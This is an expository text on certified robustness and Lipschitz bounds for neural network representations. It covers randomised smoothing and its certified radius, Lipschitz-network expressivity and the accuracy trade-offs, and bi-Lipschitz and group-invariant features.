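A contractive autoencoder applies the penalty to the features themselves and needs no noise. It consists of an encoder Φ, which computes the features, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from them. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, added a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian to the usual reconstruction error. In its squared form, the loss is

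reconstruction error + λ‖J(x)‖²_F,

averaged over the training inputs, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. On a range of datasets, this method matched or beat other regularised autoencoders, including denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a clean input from a noisy copy.

Minimizing the penalty alone would make the features constant, but the decoder needs features that distinguish one training input from another. The encoder therefore stays sensitive mainly in the directions in which the data vary. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Bengio and colleagues, 2012) uses this sensitivity to generate new samples. It takes the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian as the directions of plausible variation around a data point, and the singular values as a measure of how far the data can plausibly vary in each direction.

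### Why the penalty certifies nothing

The penalty is an average over the training data, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest point anywhere. Suppose one score has a gradient of length 1 at 49,999 training images and of length 100 at one more. The mean squared length is about 1.2, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 100.

The slope may be even larger between the training points. For example, the feature s(1000x), where s is the sigmoid and x is a single number, has a slope of 250 at x = 0. If no training input lies within 0.1 of zero, the feature is almost perfectly flat at every training input, so the penalty is practically zero. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.1 would often sample the steep region around zero, but noise of standard deviation 0.01 would almost never reach it.

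Random noise also has only a small component in the worst direction, so training with noise seldom exposes the network to the disturbances an attacker would choose. It can still help, and Kindermans and Staats found that it removed most adversarial errors on their artificial task. However, certifying the trained network would still require an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant.

### Averaging over noise at prediction time

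Randomised smoothing leaves the trained function f alone and changes how it is used. For an input x, the smoothed function is

f̂(x) = E f(x + w),

where w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry. If f takes values between 0 and 1, then f̂ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), even if f has none.

To see why, let u be a unit vector. Moving x in the direction u shifts the bell curve over which f is averaged. Differentiating the Gaussian density gives the rate of change of f̂ in that direction:

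u·∇f̂(x) = E[f(x + w) z]/σ², where z = u·w.

The variable z is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the average of f·z is largest when f is 1 wherever z is positive and 0 wherever z is negative. This maximum is the average of the positive part of z, which is σ/√(2π). Dividing by σ² gives the bound, 1/(σ√(2π)).

If f is 1 where a network answers "cat" and 0 elsewhere, it jumps at the boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. Its smoothed version is the share of noisy copies of the input labelled "cat", which changes gradually. If the boundary is a plane, the smoothed function has a slope of exactly 1/(σ√(2π)) there, so no smaller constant works for every f. With σ = 0.5, this constant is about 0.80. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a constant twice as large, because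 the proof uses only the fact that |f| is at most 1.

The restriction to bounded functions is necessary. Averaging 100x over noise with mean zero gives 100x again, so smoothing does not reduce the Lipschitz constant of the linear example above.

### The sharper certified radius

A smoothed classifier returns the class that the original network most often assigns to noisy copies of the input. Let p_A be the probability of this class and p_B that of the runner-up. A disturbance of length r changes each by at most r/(σ√(2π)), so the label is safe within a distance of

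(p_A − p_B)σ√(2π)/2.

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, this is about 0.50.

This calculation allows the steepest slope everywhere, but f̂ can have that slope only where its value is ½. When almost all noisy copies agree, f̂ is close to 1 and has to be flatter. Let p = f̂(x), and again look for the f that maximises the average of f·z, now with the requirement that f averages to p. The best choice is to set f to 1 where z is largest and continue downwards until those values have total probability p. If Ψ is the standard normal distribution function (called G in the section on random noise) and ψ its density, the cut-off is z = −σΨ⁻¹(p). The steepest possible slope is then

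ψ(Ψ⁻¹(p))/σ.

The derivative of Ψ⁻¹ at p is 1/ψ(Ψ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the two factors cancel, so Ψ⁻¹(f̂(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, which is Salman and colleagues' second lemma. As Brau and colleagues put it, smoothing enforces a Lipschitz constraint by convolution instead of by construction.

A disturbance of length r can therefore lower Ψ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raise Ψ⁻¹ of any other class's probability by at most r/σ. The winning class stays ahead as long as r is less than

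R = (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

In the example, Ψ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Ψ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. As p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0, R grows without limit, while the simpler radius never exceeds 0.63 at this noise level.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this radius by a different method and showed that it is the largest that can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone. For any longer disturbance, some classifier with the same probabilities would change its label. In the two-class case, that classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the disturbance.

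With two classes, R simplifies to σΨ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues used this formula to predict the distance to a network's nearest error, but for the majority vote it is a theorem that holds for any boundary shape. The original network may still have an adversarial example 0.02 away from an image whose vote is certified to a distance of 0.64.

### How many samples a certificate needs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies and use the number assigned to that class to find a lower limit on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above ½, they set p_B to 1 minus the limit and calculate R. Otherwise, they abstain.

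If 90% of the copies agree and σ = 0.5, then 100,000 copies certify a radius of about 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 1,000 copies, the radius is about 0.56. Larger radii are harder to certify because they depend on evidence that disagreement is very rare. Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 copies, R can't exceed about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million copies.

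Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, a 2018 graphics card. Prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. A disturbance slightly shorter than R can bring the vote close to a tie, so an attacker can make the program abstain without making it give a wrong label.

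Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. The second objection seems overstated. When all the copies agree, reducing the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number needed for the same radius. But the chance never reaches zero, and each certificate requires thousands of passes through the network, compared with one for a 1-Lipschitz network.

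### What larger noise does to accuracy

A larger σ gives larger radii for the same vote but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different noise levels and certified 500 test images. The table shows the best noise level for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
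| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At σ = 0.5, the noise on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a length of about 194, far more than the certified radius of 1. The network can still recognise many objects because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and largely cancels over a region. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, for example, reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.125, but it also removes fine texture.

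Cohen and colleagues use the same effect to argue that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise and so obtain larger radii. Part of this gain is only a change of scale, because replacing each pixel with a 4 by 4 block of identical pixels also makes the Euclidean norm of a given visible change four times as large.

A network trained only on clean images does badly on these noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues train theirs with the same noise they use for prediction. Training with noise helps raise p_A, but it does not certify anything by itself.

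Salman and colleagues went further and trained on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier. Their attack changes the input to lower the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies. An earlier attack raised the average loss instead. Suppose two copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Lowering the second to 0.0001 adds 2.3 to the average cross-entropy loss, but only lowers the average probability from 0.500 to 0.495. The earlier attack can therefore keep raising the loss on copies that are already misclassified, with little effect on the average probability.

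With this training, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 22% to 38% at radius 1. The certification method was the same, so the gain came from better base networks.

### Denoising before classification

Since the radius formula assumes nothing about f, f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier. The program adds Gaussian noise to the image, the denoiser removes as much of it as it can, and the classifier labels the result. The certificate holds even if the denoiser has a very large Lipschitz constant or makes mistakes, because these only lower p_A. With the denoiser, a classifier trained on clean images can be smoothed without retraining. Hu and colleagues report that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, improve the results of smoothing when used as denoisers.

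The added noise makes the guarantee possible. Without it, a denoiser that cleans the incoming image is just another network, and an attacker can search for disturbances that pass through it. Brau and colleagues list denoising front ends among the defences that seemed to work until researchers tried stronger attacks. With smoothing, the denoiser has to process every noisy copy, which adds to an already large amount of computation. It can also only estimate detail that the noise has hidden, and the estimate may be wrong when σ is large.

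### Smoothed and deterministic results on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing certified more ImageNet images at radius 1 than the best deterministic method that Hu and colleagues report in 2026. Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters, which certified 37% of images and had a clean accuracy of 57%. The LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters certified 22.4% and had a clean accuracy of 41.0%. Neither network trained on generated images.

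The 37% comes from a sample of 500 images, so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the difference. Smoothing can now do better than that, since adversarial training and diffusion denoisers came later.

The smoothed network with σ = 0.25 also certifies a larger share of images than the largest LipNeXt at the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). It certifies at least 49% there, because any image certified at 0.5 is also certified at smaller radii, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2%.

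This is probably because smoothing lets the base network use any weights that classify noisy images well, while a 1-Lipschitz network has to meet its constraint in every layer. LipNeXt, however, needs only one pass per image, and its certificate has no sampling error, although it still depends on correct arithmetic. The percentages therefore reflect different guarantees. Smoothing is the better choice if a 99.9% guarantee and thousands of passes per image are acceptable, but not for a system that has to certify images in real time.

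### Smoothing features instead of labels

The same argument gives a stability bound for a whole vector of features. Suppose that no feature vector Φ(x) is longer than B, and let Φ̂(x) be the average of Φ(x + w) over the noise. For any unit vector v in the feature space, the single number v·Φ lies between −B and B. Its smoothed version changes at a rate of at most B times the average of |z|, divided by σ². The average of |z| is σ√(2/π), so

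‖Φ̂(x) − Φ̂(x′)‖ ≤ (B/σ)√(2/π)‖x − x′‖.

This is stability to additive noise as defined in the first section, with L ≈ 0.80B/σ whatever the number of features. CLIP's embeddings, once scaled to length 1, have B = 1, so smoothing them with σ = 0.5 gives L ≈ 1.6. Suppose an image search compares a smoothed embedding with stored vectors, the nearest 0.2 away and the next 1.0 away. The nearest vector stays the same as long as the embedding moves by less than 0.4. The bound guarantees this for any disturbance shorter than 0.25.

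Averaging can also shorten the features, because the embeddings of an image's noisy copies partly cancel when they point in different directions. Scaling the average back to length 1 then undoes some of the benefit. For an average of length 0.4, this rescaling raises the local constant from 1.6 to about 4.

As with labels, the bound applies only to the exact average. The mean of n sampled feature vectors has a root-mean-square error of at most B/√n, which is about 0.03 for B = 1 and 1,000 samples. A certificate has to allow for this error at both the clean and the disturbed input. Reusing the same 1,000 noise vectors for every input would make the output repeatable, but the bound would no longer be guaranteed, because the output would be an average of 1,000 shifted copies of Φ, and if Φ jumps at a boundary, each copy can still jump.

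## What does a small Lipschitz constant cost in accuracy, data and model size?

Networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant still make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks. The LipNeXt with the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has 256 million parameters and was trained with extra generated images, and it labels 88.2% of clean test images correctly. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 to 93.0% without generated images and with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

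Researchers have offered several explanations for the lower accuracy of networks with small Lipschitz constants. These networks might be unable to express the right functions, robustness might conflict with accuracy, or the networks might need more parameters or more training images. The first explanation has become much less plausible since 2018, while the need for more images has good experimental support.

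### What ReLU networks can express

A 1-Lipschitz network can't reproduce a function with a slope above 1, such as x² on a wide interval. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that there are also 1-Lipschitz functions that ReLU networks with a limited product bound can't reproduce. Their theorem measures a change by its largest absolute entry (the ℓ∞ norm) instead of its Euclidean length, so a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

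The proof gives each function a score for how much its slope varies along a line. The score is the sum of all absolute changes in slope plus the absolute slopes at the two ends, so a straight line with slope 1 has a score of 2. A ReLU never raises the score, and a linear layer raises it by at most a factor equal to its norm, so a network with product bound k has a score of at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1, so its score is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which requires k ≥ 2. The function sin x is also 1-Lipschitz, but each period adds 4 to the score, so ten periods require a product bound of at least 20.

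Much of this limitation comes from the product bound. Huster and colleagues show that bounding two layers together, over all patterns of active neurons, gives the correct Lipschitz constant of 1 for the usual ReLU network that computes |x|.

They also claim that their theorem's limits apply to networks with bounded spectral norms, because the spectral norm never exceeds the ℓ∞ norm. That inequality is false, since a matrix with the single column (1, 1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. Even if it were true, a bound on the spectral norm would allow more networks than the same bound on the ℓ∞ norm, so the theorem wouldn't carry over.

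*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a separate result for the Euclidean case. Suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and every activation is 1-Lipschitz and monotonic, like the ReLU. If the network's single output has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear. A network with these constraints therefore cannot equal |x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0 but is not linear. An inactive ReLU blocks part of the gradient, and the other layers cannot restore its length.

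This theorem rules out exact equality, but a deep enough ReLU network can approximate |x| as closely as we like on a bounded interval. The construction places x on a line through the origin of a plane, so that positive and negative inputs lie on opposite rays. Each layer rotates the plane until one coordinate of the positive ray is slightly negative, and the ReLU sets that coordinate to zero. A bias keeps the other coordinate positive. If each layer turns the positive ray by 180/n degrees, the two rays coincide after n layers. The output is then |x| for negative x and cos(π/n)ⁿ·x for positive x. With 10 layers the slope on the positive side is 0.61, and with 100 layers it is 0.95. Every matrix has spectral norm 1, so the network satisfies the Euclidean constraint, but it needs more layers to approximate |x| more closely.

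Anil and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to a small Lipschitz constant by training networks on a task whose best solution is a cone with slope 1 almost everywhere. A perfect network scores 1. With 128 inputs, ReLU networks scored 0.51 with three layers and 0.60 with seven. Networks using MaxMin, which sorts entries in pairs, scored 0.87 and 0.95, and networks that sorted all of a layer's entries together scored 1.00 at both depths.

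### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

Anil and colleagues also proved that sorting networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Their proof applies to any family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed, bounded set that has two properties:

- The maximum and the minimum of any two members also belong to the family.
- For any two inputs x and y, some member takes any chosen values a and b there, provided that |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖.

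To approximate a target f, we choose, for each pair of inputs x and y, a member of the class that equals f at both. For a fixed x, the minimum of these members over enough, but finitely many, y still equals f at x and exceeds f by at most ε anywhere. Taking the maximum of such minima over finitely many x then gives a function within ε of f everywhere.

A linear function provides the second property. MaxMin provides the first, since a network can run two smaller networks side by side and sort their outputs. But combining their first layers can raise the spectral norm to √2 even if each layer has norm 1. The theorem avoids this by limiting the Euclidean length of each row of the first weight matrix and the sum of absolute values in each row of the later ones. Anil and colleagues left open whether networks with a spectral norm of at most 1 in every layer can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz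 function, though their experiments found none that these networks failed to approximate.

*Sandwich Slice* (2026) cites later work showing that sorting networks can represent every piecewise-linear Lipschitz function exactly, and giving explicit bounds on the depth and width needed to approximate other functions.

ReLU networks can do the same if they use the residual layers described in the section on design. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, build their proof on layers of the form

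x − 2WᵀReLU(Wx + b),

where W has spectral norm at most 1. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and b = 0, this layer maps (1, 3) to (3, 1) and leaves (3, 1) unchanged. It therefore computes the maximum and minimum of a pair, just as MaxMin does.

Their first theorem allows any width and depth. It requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't limit the norm of the first linear map. Existing networks of this type do limit that norm, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The second theorem constrains every layer explicitly and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The network passes a copy of the input through all its layers, computes one linear piece at a time and keeps a running maximum. The theorem doesn't limit how many layers this takes.

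All five results concern networks with a single output:

| Result | Distance between inputs | Constraint on the network | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huster and colleagues | Largest entry | ReLU, with a product bound in the ℓ∞ norm | The absolute value requires a bound of at least 2 |
| Anil and colleagues, ReLU | Euclidean | Spectral norms of at most 1 | No network equals the absolute value |
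| Anil and colleagues, sorting | Any ℓp norm, including Euclidean | Row limits in every layer | Approximates every 1-Lipschitz function |
| Murari and colleagues, any width | Euclidean | First map free, whole network 1-Lipschitz | Approximates every 1-Lipschitz function |
| Murari and colleagues, width d + 3 | Euclidean | Explicit limits in every layer | Approximates every 1-Lipschitz function |

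A classifier with ten classes outputs ten scores, but Brau and colleagues know of no general theorem for vector outputs. Murari and colleagues approximate vector-valued 1-Lipschitz functions, but with networks that need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. Another option is to use a separate scalar network for each output. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) notes that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the whole vector can then be √m times that of each network for m outputs, or about 3.2 times for ten.

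The loss is smaller for certification. Bounding each score separately, instead of the whole vector, reduces a classifier's certified radius by at most 29%.

### Do separated classes make accuracy and robustness compatible?

If images of different classes are never close together, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose there are two classes, and let D₊(x) and D₋(x) be the Euclidean distances from x to the nearest known image of each. Define the score

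f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x))/2

and let its sign decide the class. Each distance is 1-Lipschitz, so f is too. At an image of the positive class, D₊ is zero. If every negative image is at least c away, the score there is at least c/2, so no disturbance shorter than c/2 can change the label. The classifier is correct on every known image and has a certified radius of at least c/2.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) used this kind of argument with ℓ∞ distances and found that the classes in several standard image datasets are more than twice the usual attack size apart. Huster and colleagues had proved a similar result for every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean. In their measurements, 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least a Euclidean distance of 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A classifier could therefore certify 95% of the images at a radius of 2.29, which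 is 16 times the common test radius of 36/255.

That classifier is a nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels. It gives a new photograph the label of the stored image with the most similar pixel values, even if the two show different things. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that their version would probably generalise badly.

The argument would work equally well with random labels. In any finite set of distinct images, the smallest distance between images with different labels is positive, so some classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant labels the whole set correctly. This does not show whether the correct labels of new images can be learned from the old ones. The smallest distance can also shrink as the dataset grows, since a larger dataset is more likely to contain two similar images with different labels.

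### How the loss sets the trade-off

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2022) argues that 1-Lipschitz classifiers can be as accurate as ordinary ones. If a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant 100, dividing them by 100 reduces the constant to 1 without changing any predicted label. A 1-Lipschitz classifier can therefore have any decision boundary that a classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant can have.

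The temperature changes how the training loss responds to the scores, but not the set of available classifiers. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 0.2 on a correctly classified image. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 55%, so the cross-entropy loss is still high and training still favours a larger margin. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/32 raises the probability to 99.8%. The loss on this image is then almost zero, and training can concentrate on images that the network gets wrong. Lowering the temperature therefore favours accuracy over large margins.

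Rescaling a network after training leaves its certified radii unchanged, so the temperature has to change during training.

The argument covers only labels, and a small constant still limits how quickly a network can become confident as its input changes. Going from 99% confidence in one class to 99% confidence in another requires the gap between their scores to change by 2 ln 99, or about 9.2. With L = 1, the input must move a distance of at least 6.5, which is further than the 4.58 that separates most CIFAR-10 images from other classes. With L = 35, the minimum distance is 0.19.

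This argument, like the one from separated classes, shows that a suitable classifier exists. It doesn't establish how many training images are needed to find one that also works on new data.

### Training at different constants

Chiron and colleagues compared Lipschitz constants directly by training versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same loss but different product bounds, from 1 to 128. They kept the temperature at 1, so raising L has the same effect on the loss as lowering the temperature of a 1-Lipschitz network. They also attacked each network with AutoAttack, a set of strong attack algorithms, using disturbances of length up to 0.5.

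| Lipschitz bound | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| None | 93.0% | – | 0.3% |

The network with L = 4 did better than the one with L = 1 in every column, so reducing L from 4 to 1 lowered accuracy and brought no benefit. Above L = 4, there was a trade-off. Raising L from 4 to 128 added 10 points of clean accuracy but removed almost all the certificates, because at L = 128 an image needs a margin of 25.6 to be certified at 36/255, compared with 0.8 at L = 4.

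This trade-off varies between networks. BRONet, trained without generated images, had a clean accuracy of 81.6% and a certified accuracy of 70.6% at the same radius, both higher than the L = 4 network's. BRONet is larger and uses different layers and a different loss.

Much of the loss in accuracy also seems to come from requiring a proof of robustness. Chiron and colleagues trained an unconstrained ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, and it reached 87.0% accuracy on clean inputs and 61.9% under the same attacks. No constrained network in the table matched its accuracy under attack, but it has no certificate, and stronger attacks might lower that accuracy.

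The method in *LiST*, which has the same name, chooses L automatically. After each pass through the data, it checks whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. It lowers L if the network is overconfident and raises L if the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10, which gave a clean accuracy of 86.6%. Subtracting an offset from the correct class's score during training made the network more robust, with 63.1% certified accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy to 76.9%. The L that makes confidence match accuracy may therefore not be the one that certifies the most images.

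### Does a small constant require a large model?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training labels in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms.

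The proof works by counting functions. On the inputs that the theorem assumes, the values of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L vary by only about L/√d, so the chance that it matches the noise in n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can produce roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

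CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. A model with 10 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 3.9, and a constant of 1 would require about 150 million parameters. Fitting the labels with no limit on the constant takes only about 50,000 parameters, one per label.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so the image doesn't fully determine the label. The bound shrinks as the noise does.
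- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that Lipschitz functions of them concentrate around their mean as they do for Gaussian noise. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The inputs have a length of about 1.
- The parameters have a limited size, and the model's output changes in a controlled way when they change.

The theorem's assumption that inputs have length 1 greatly affects the bound for images. If each of the 3,072 pixel values has a standard deviation of 0.25, images typically lie at a distance of about 14 from their mean. Shrinking them to length 1 makes every slope 14 times steeper, so a constant of 3.9 in the theorem's units is about 0.28 in pixel units. Photographs also occupy far fewer than 3,072 independent directions. If they occupied 100, the bound for 10 million parameters would fall from 3.9 to 0.7 before converting to pixel units.

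*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) removes the assumption about the shape of the data. Its bound is of order √(n/p), without the factor d. For 50,000 images and 10 million parameters, the bound is about 0.07, which is too low to explain why certified networks need to be large.

The theorem also applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images of 150,528 values each, the same formula would require about 190 billion parameters for a constant of 1. The largest LipNeXt has a constant of 1 with 2 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two constants are in different units and LipNeXt doesn't have to fit every noisy label.

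The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a large model will have a small Lipschitz constant. It gives only a lower bound on the constant, and ordinary training can end far above it. In practice, adding parameters has helped certified networks only modestly. For example, doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points.

### How much more data do certified networks need?

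Adding training images has a larger effect. Brau and colleagues report that Prach and Lampert (2025), in *Intriguing properties of robust classification*, found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 5 percentage points each time the training set doubles. At that rate, a gain of 20 points takes four doublings, from 50,000 images to 800,000.

The gains from extra images on CIFAR-10 suggest that current networks fit their training images well enough but don't generalise fully to new ones. In 2018, Huster and colleagues concluded that their small digit classifiers were failing to fit the data, because certified accuracy was similar on training and test images and extra capacity hardly improved the certificates on training images. If that were still the main problem, more images would help little.

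In theory, a small Lipschitz constant L should reduce the gap between training and test performance. Chiron and colleagues cite upper bounds on this gap that grow in proportion to L/√n, where n is the number of training examples. For a fixed margin, halving L therefore tightens the bound as much as quadrupling the data. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't predict the accuracy of a particular network.

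Chiron and colleagues also ran their method on smaller parts of CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Chosen constant | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 34.7 | 86.9% | 25.8% |
| 25,000 | 27.1 | 83.7% | 30.1% |
| 10,000 | 15.7 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| 5,000 | 12.9 | 71.7% | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 52.5% | 30.1% |

Certified accuracy rose when the training set shrank from 50,000 to 10,000 images, but the method also chose a smaller constant each time, probably because fewer images justify less confident predictions. The smaller constants moved the networks towards the robust end of the trade-off, so the table mixes the effect of the data with the effect of L and does not clearly contradict Prach and Lampert. The certified figures are also uncertain. For the full training set, Chiron and colleagues report 25.8% in this table and an average of 34.5% over three runs elsewhere,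 with the same chosen constant.

Generated images are an easier way to enlarge a training set. Brau and colleagues report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to 8 points in some cases. At Prach and Lampert's rate, one and a half doublings of the training set would give about the same gain.

Brau and colleagues doubt that this can continue indefinitely, and results from adversarial training support their doubt. The best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 reached 74% accuracy under attack, without certificates. Its training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimate that accuracy would level off at around 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

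## Is an upper bound enough to make a representation useful?

An upper bound alone doesn't make a representation useful. A representation that gives every input the same features has a Lipschitz constant of 0 but carries no information.

The size of L also means little by itself, because rescaling the features changes L but not the certified radii. L has to be compared with the distances between the features of inputs that a system needs to tell apart. Suppose a system labels an image by the nearest stored feature vector, and the vectors for "cat" and "dog" are a distance m apart. Noise of length r moves the features of the stored cat image by at most Lr, so the label cannot change while r < m/(2L). With m = 10 and L = 1, this certified radius is 5, and it is still 5 if the features are divided by 10, which gives m = 1 and L = 0.1.

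### What the lower half of the bound adds

A bi-Lipschitz representation satisfies

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs, with a greater than zero. The upper half is the usual stability bound, with b in place of L. The lower half prevents different inputs from having nearly equal features. The ratio b/a, with the tightest possible a and b, is the distortion. It is at least 1, and rescaling the features doesn't change it. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 and √5, so its distortion is 3.

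The lower bound also limits how much noise in the features can affect the recovered input, for instance when a database stores the features in compressed form. Suppose the stored vector is Φ(x) + e, and let x̂ be the input whose features are closest to it. Since Φ(x) is ‖e‖ from the stored vector, Φ(x̂) is at most ‖e‖ from it too. Φ(x) and Φ(x̂) are therefore at most 2‖e‖ apart, so x̂ is at most 2‖e‖/a from x. Without a lower bound, a tiny error in the features could correspond to a very different input.

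*Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and Mixon, 2023) shows that the distortion b/a also limits how much worse standard algorithms can do when they use the features instead of the original data. The stored item with the nearest features is at most b/a times as far from the query as the true nearest item. For k-means clustering, which minimises squared distances, using the features increases the minimised quantity by at most a factor of (b/a)².

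A classifier's scores can't satisfy the lower bound for all inputs, because any continuous map from 3,072 pixel values to ten scores gives some different images identical scores. This is partly desirable, since a classifier should ignore differences that don't affect the class. The lower bound is a reasonable requirement for general-purpose features, but a classifier needs only enough separation between classes.

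### Preserving length is not enough

The scattering transform preserves the length of a signal, as Mallat proved, but this doesn't keep the features of different signals apart. It guarantees only

‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≥ |‖x‖ − ‖y‖|.

A representation that preserves length separates a loud sound from a quiet one, but it may not separate two sounds of equal energy. For example, the single feature Φ(x) = ‖x‖ preserves length, is 1-Lipschitz, and doesn't change when the signal shifts, but it measures only the signal's overall strength.

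### Distances between orbits

A translation-invariant representation gives an image and its shifted copy the same features, although their pixels differ. Its lower constant a is therefore zero when the distance between images is Euclidean. Since the representation is meant to remove the effect of shifts, the lower bound should use a distance that is zero between an image and its shifted copies.

Let G be a group of transformations that preserve Euclidean length, such as shifts with wrap-around or reorderings of a list. The orbit of x is the set of all its transformed copies, and the distance between two orbits is

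d(x, y) = min over g in G of ‖x − gy‖.

If G contains only the identity and the swap of a signal's two samples, then (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same orbit, so the distance between their orbits is 0. The signals (3, 1) and (1, 4) are 3.61 apart in Euclidean distance, but swapping the samples of the second gives (4, 1), so their orbits are 1 apart.

Every invariant representation that is L-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance is also L-Lipschitz in orbit distance. Since Φ(y) = Φ(gy), the features of x and y differ by at most L‖x − gy‖ for every g, and minimizing over g gives L times the orbit distance. The converse also holds, because orbit distance is never larger than Euclidean distance. Replacing Euclidean distance with orbit distance therefore changes only the lower bound, not the noise bound.

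The two-sample scattering example, with features (a + b)/√2 and |a − b|/√2, has a distortion of 1, the best possible value. For example, it maps (3, 1) to (2.83, 1.41) and (1, 4) to (3.54, 2.12). These vectors are 1 apart, which equals the orbit distance between the inputs. The two distances are equal for every pair of inputs.

### Max filtering

*Group-invariant max filtering* (2022) introduced a way to build invariant features for many groups. It takes a fixed vector z, called a template, and computes

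max over g in G of ⟨x, gz⟩,

where the brackets denote the inner product. If G consists of shifts, this is the strongest match between the template and the image at any position. Moving the image moves the best match but doesn't change its strength.

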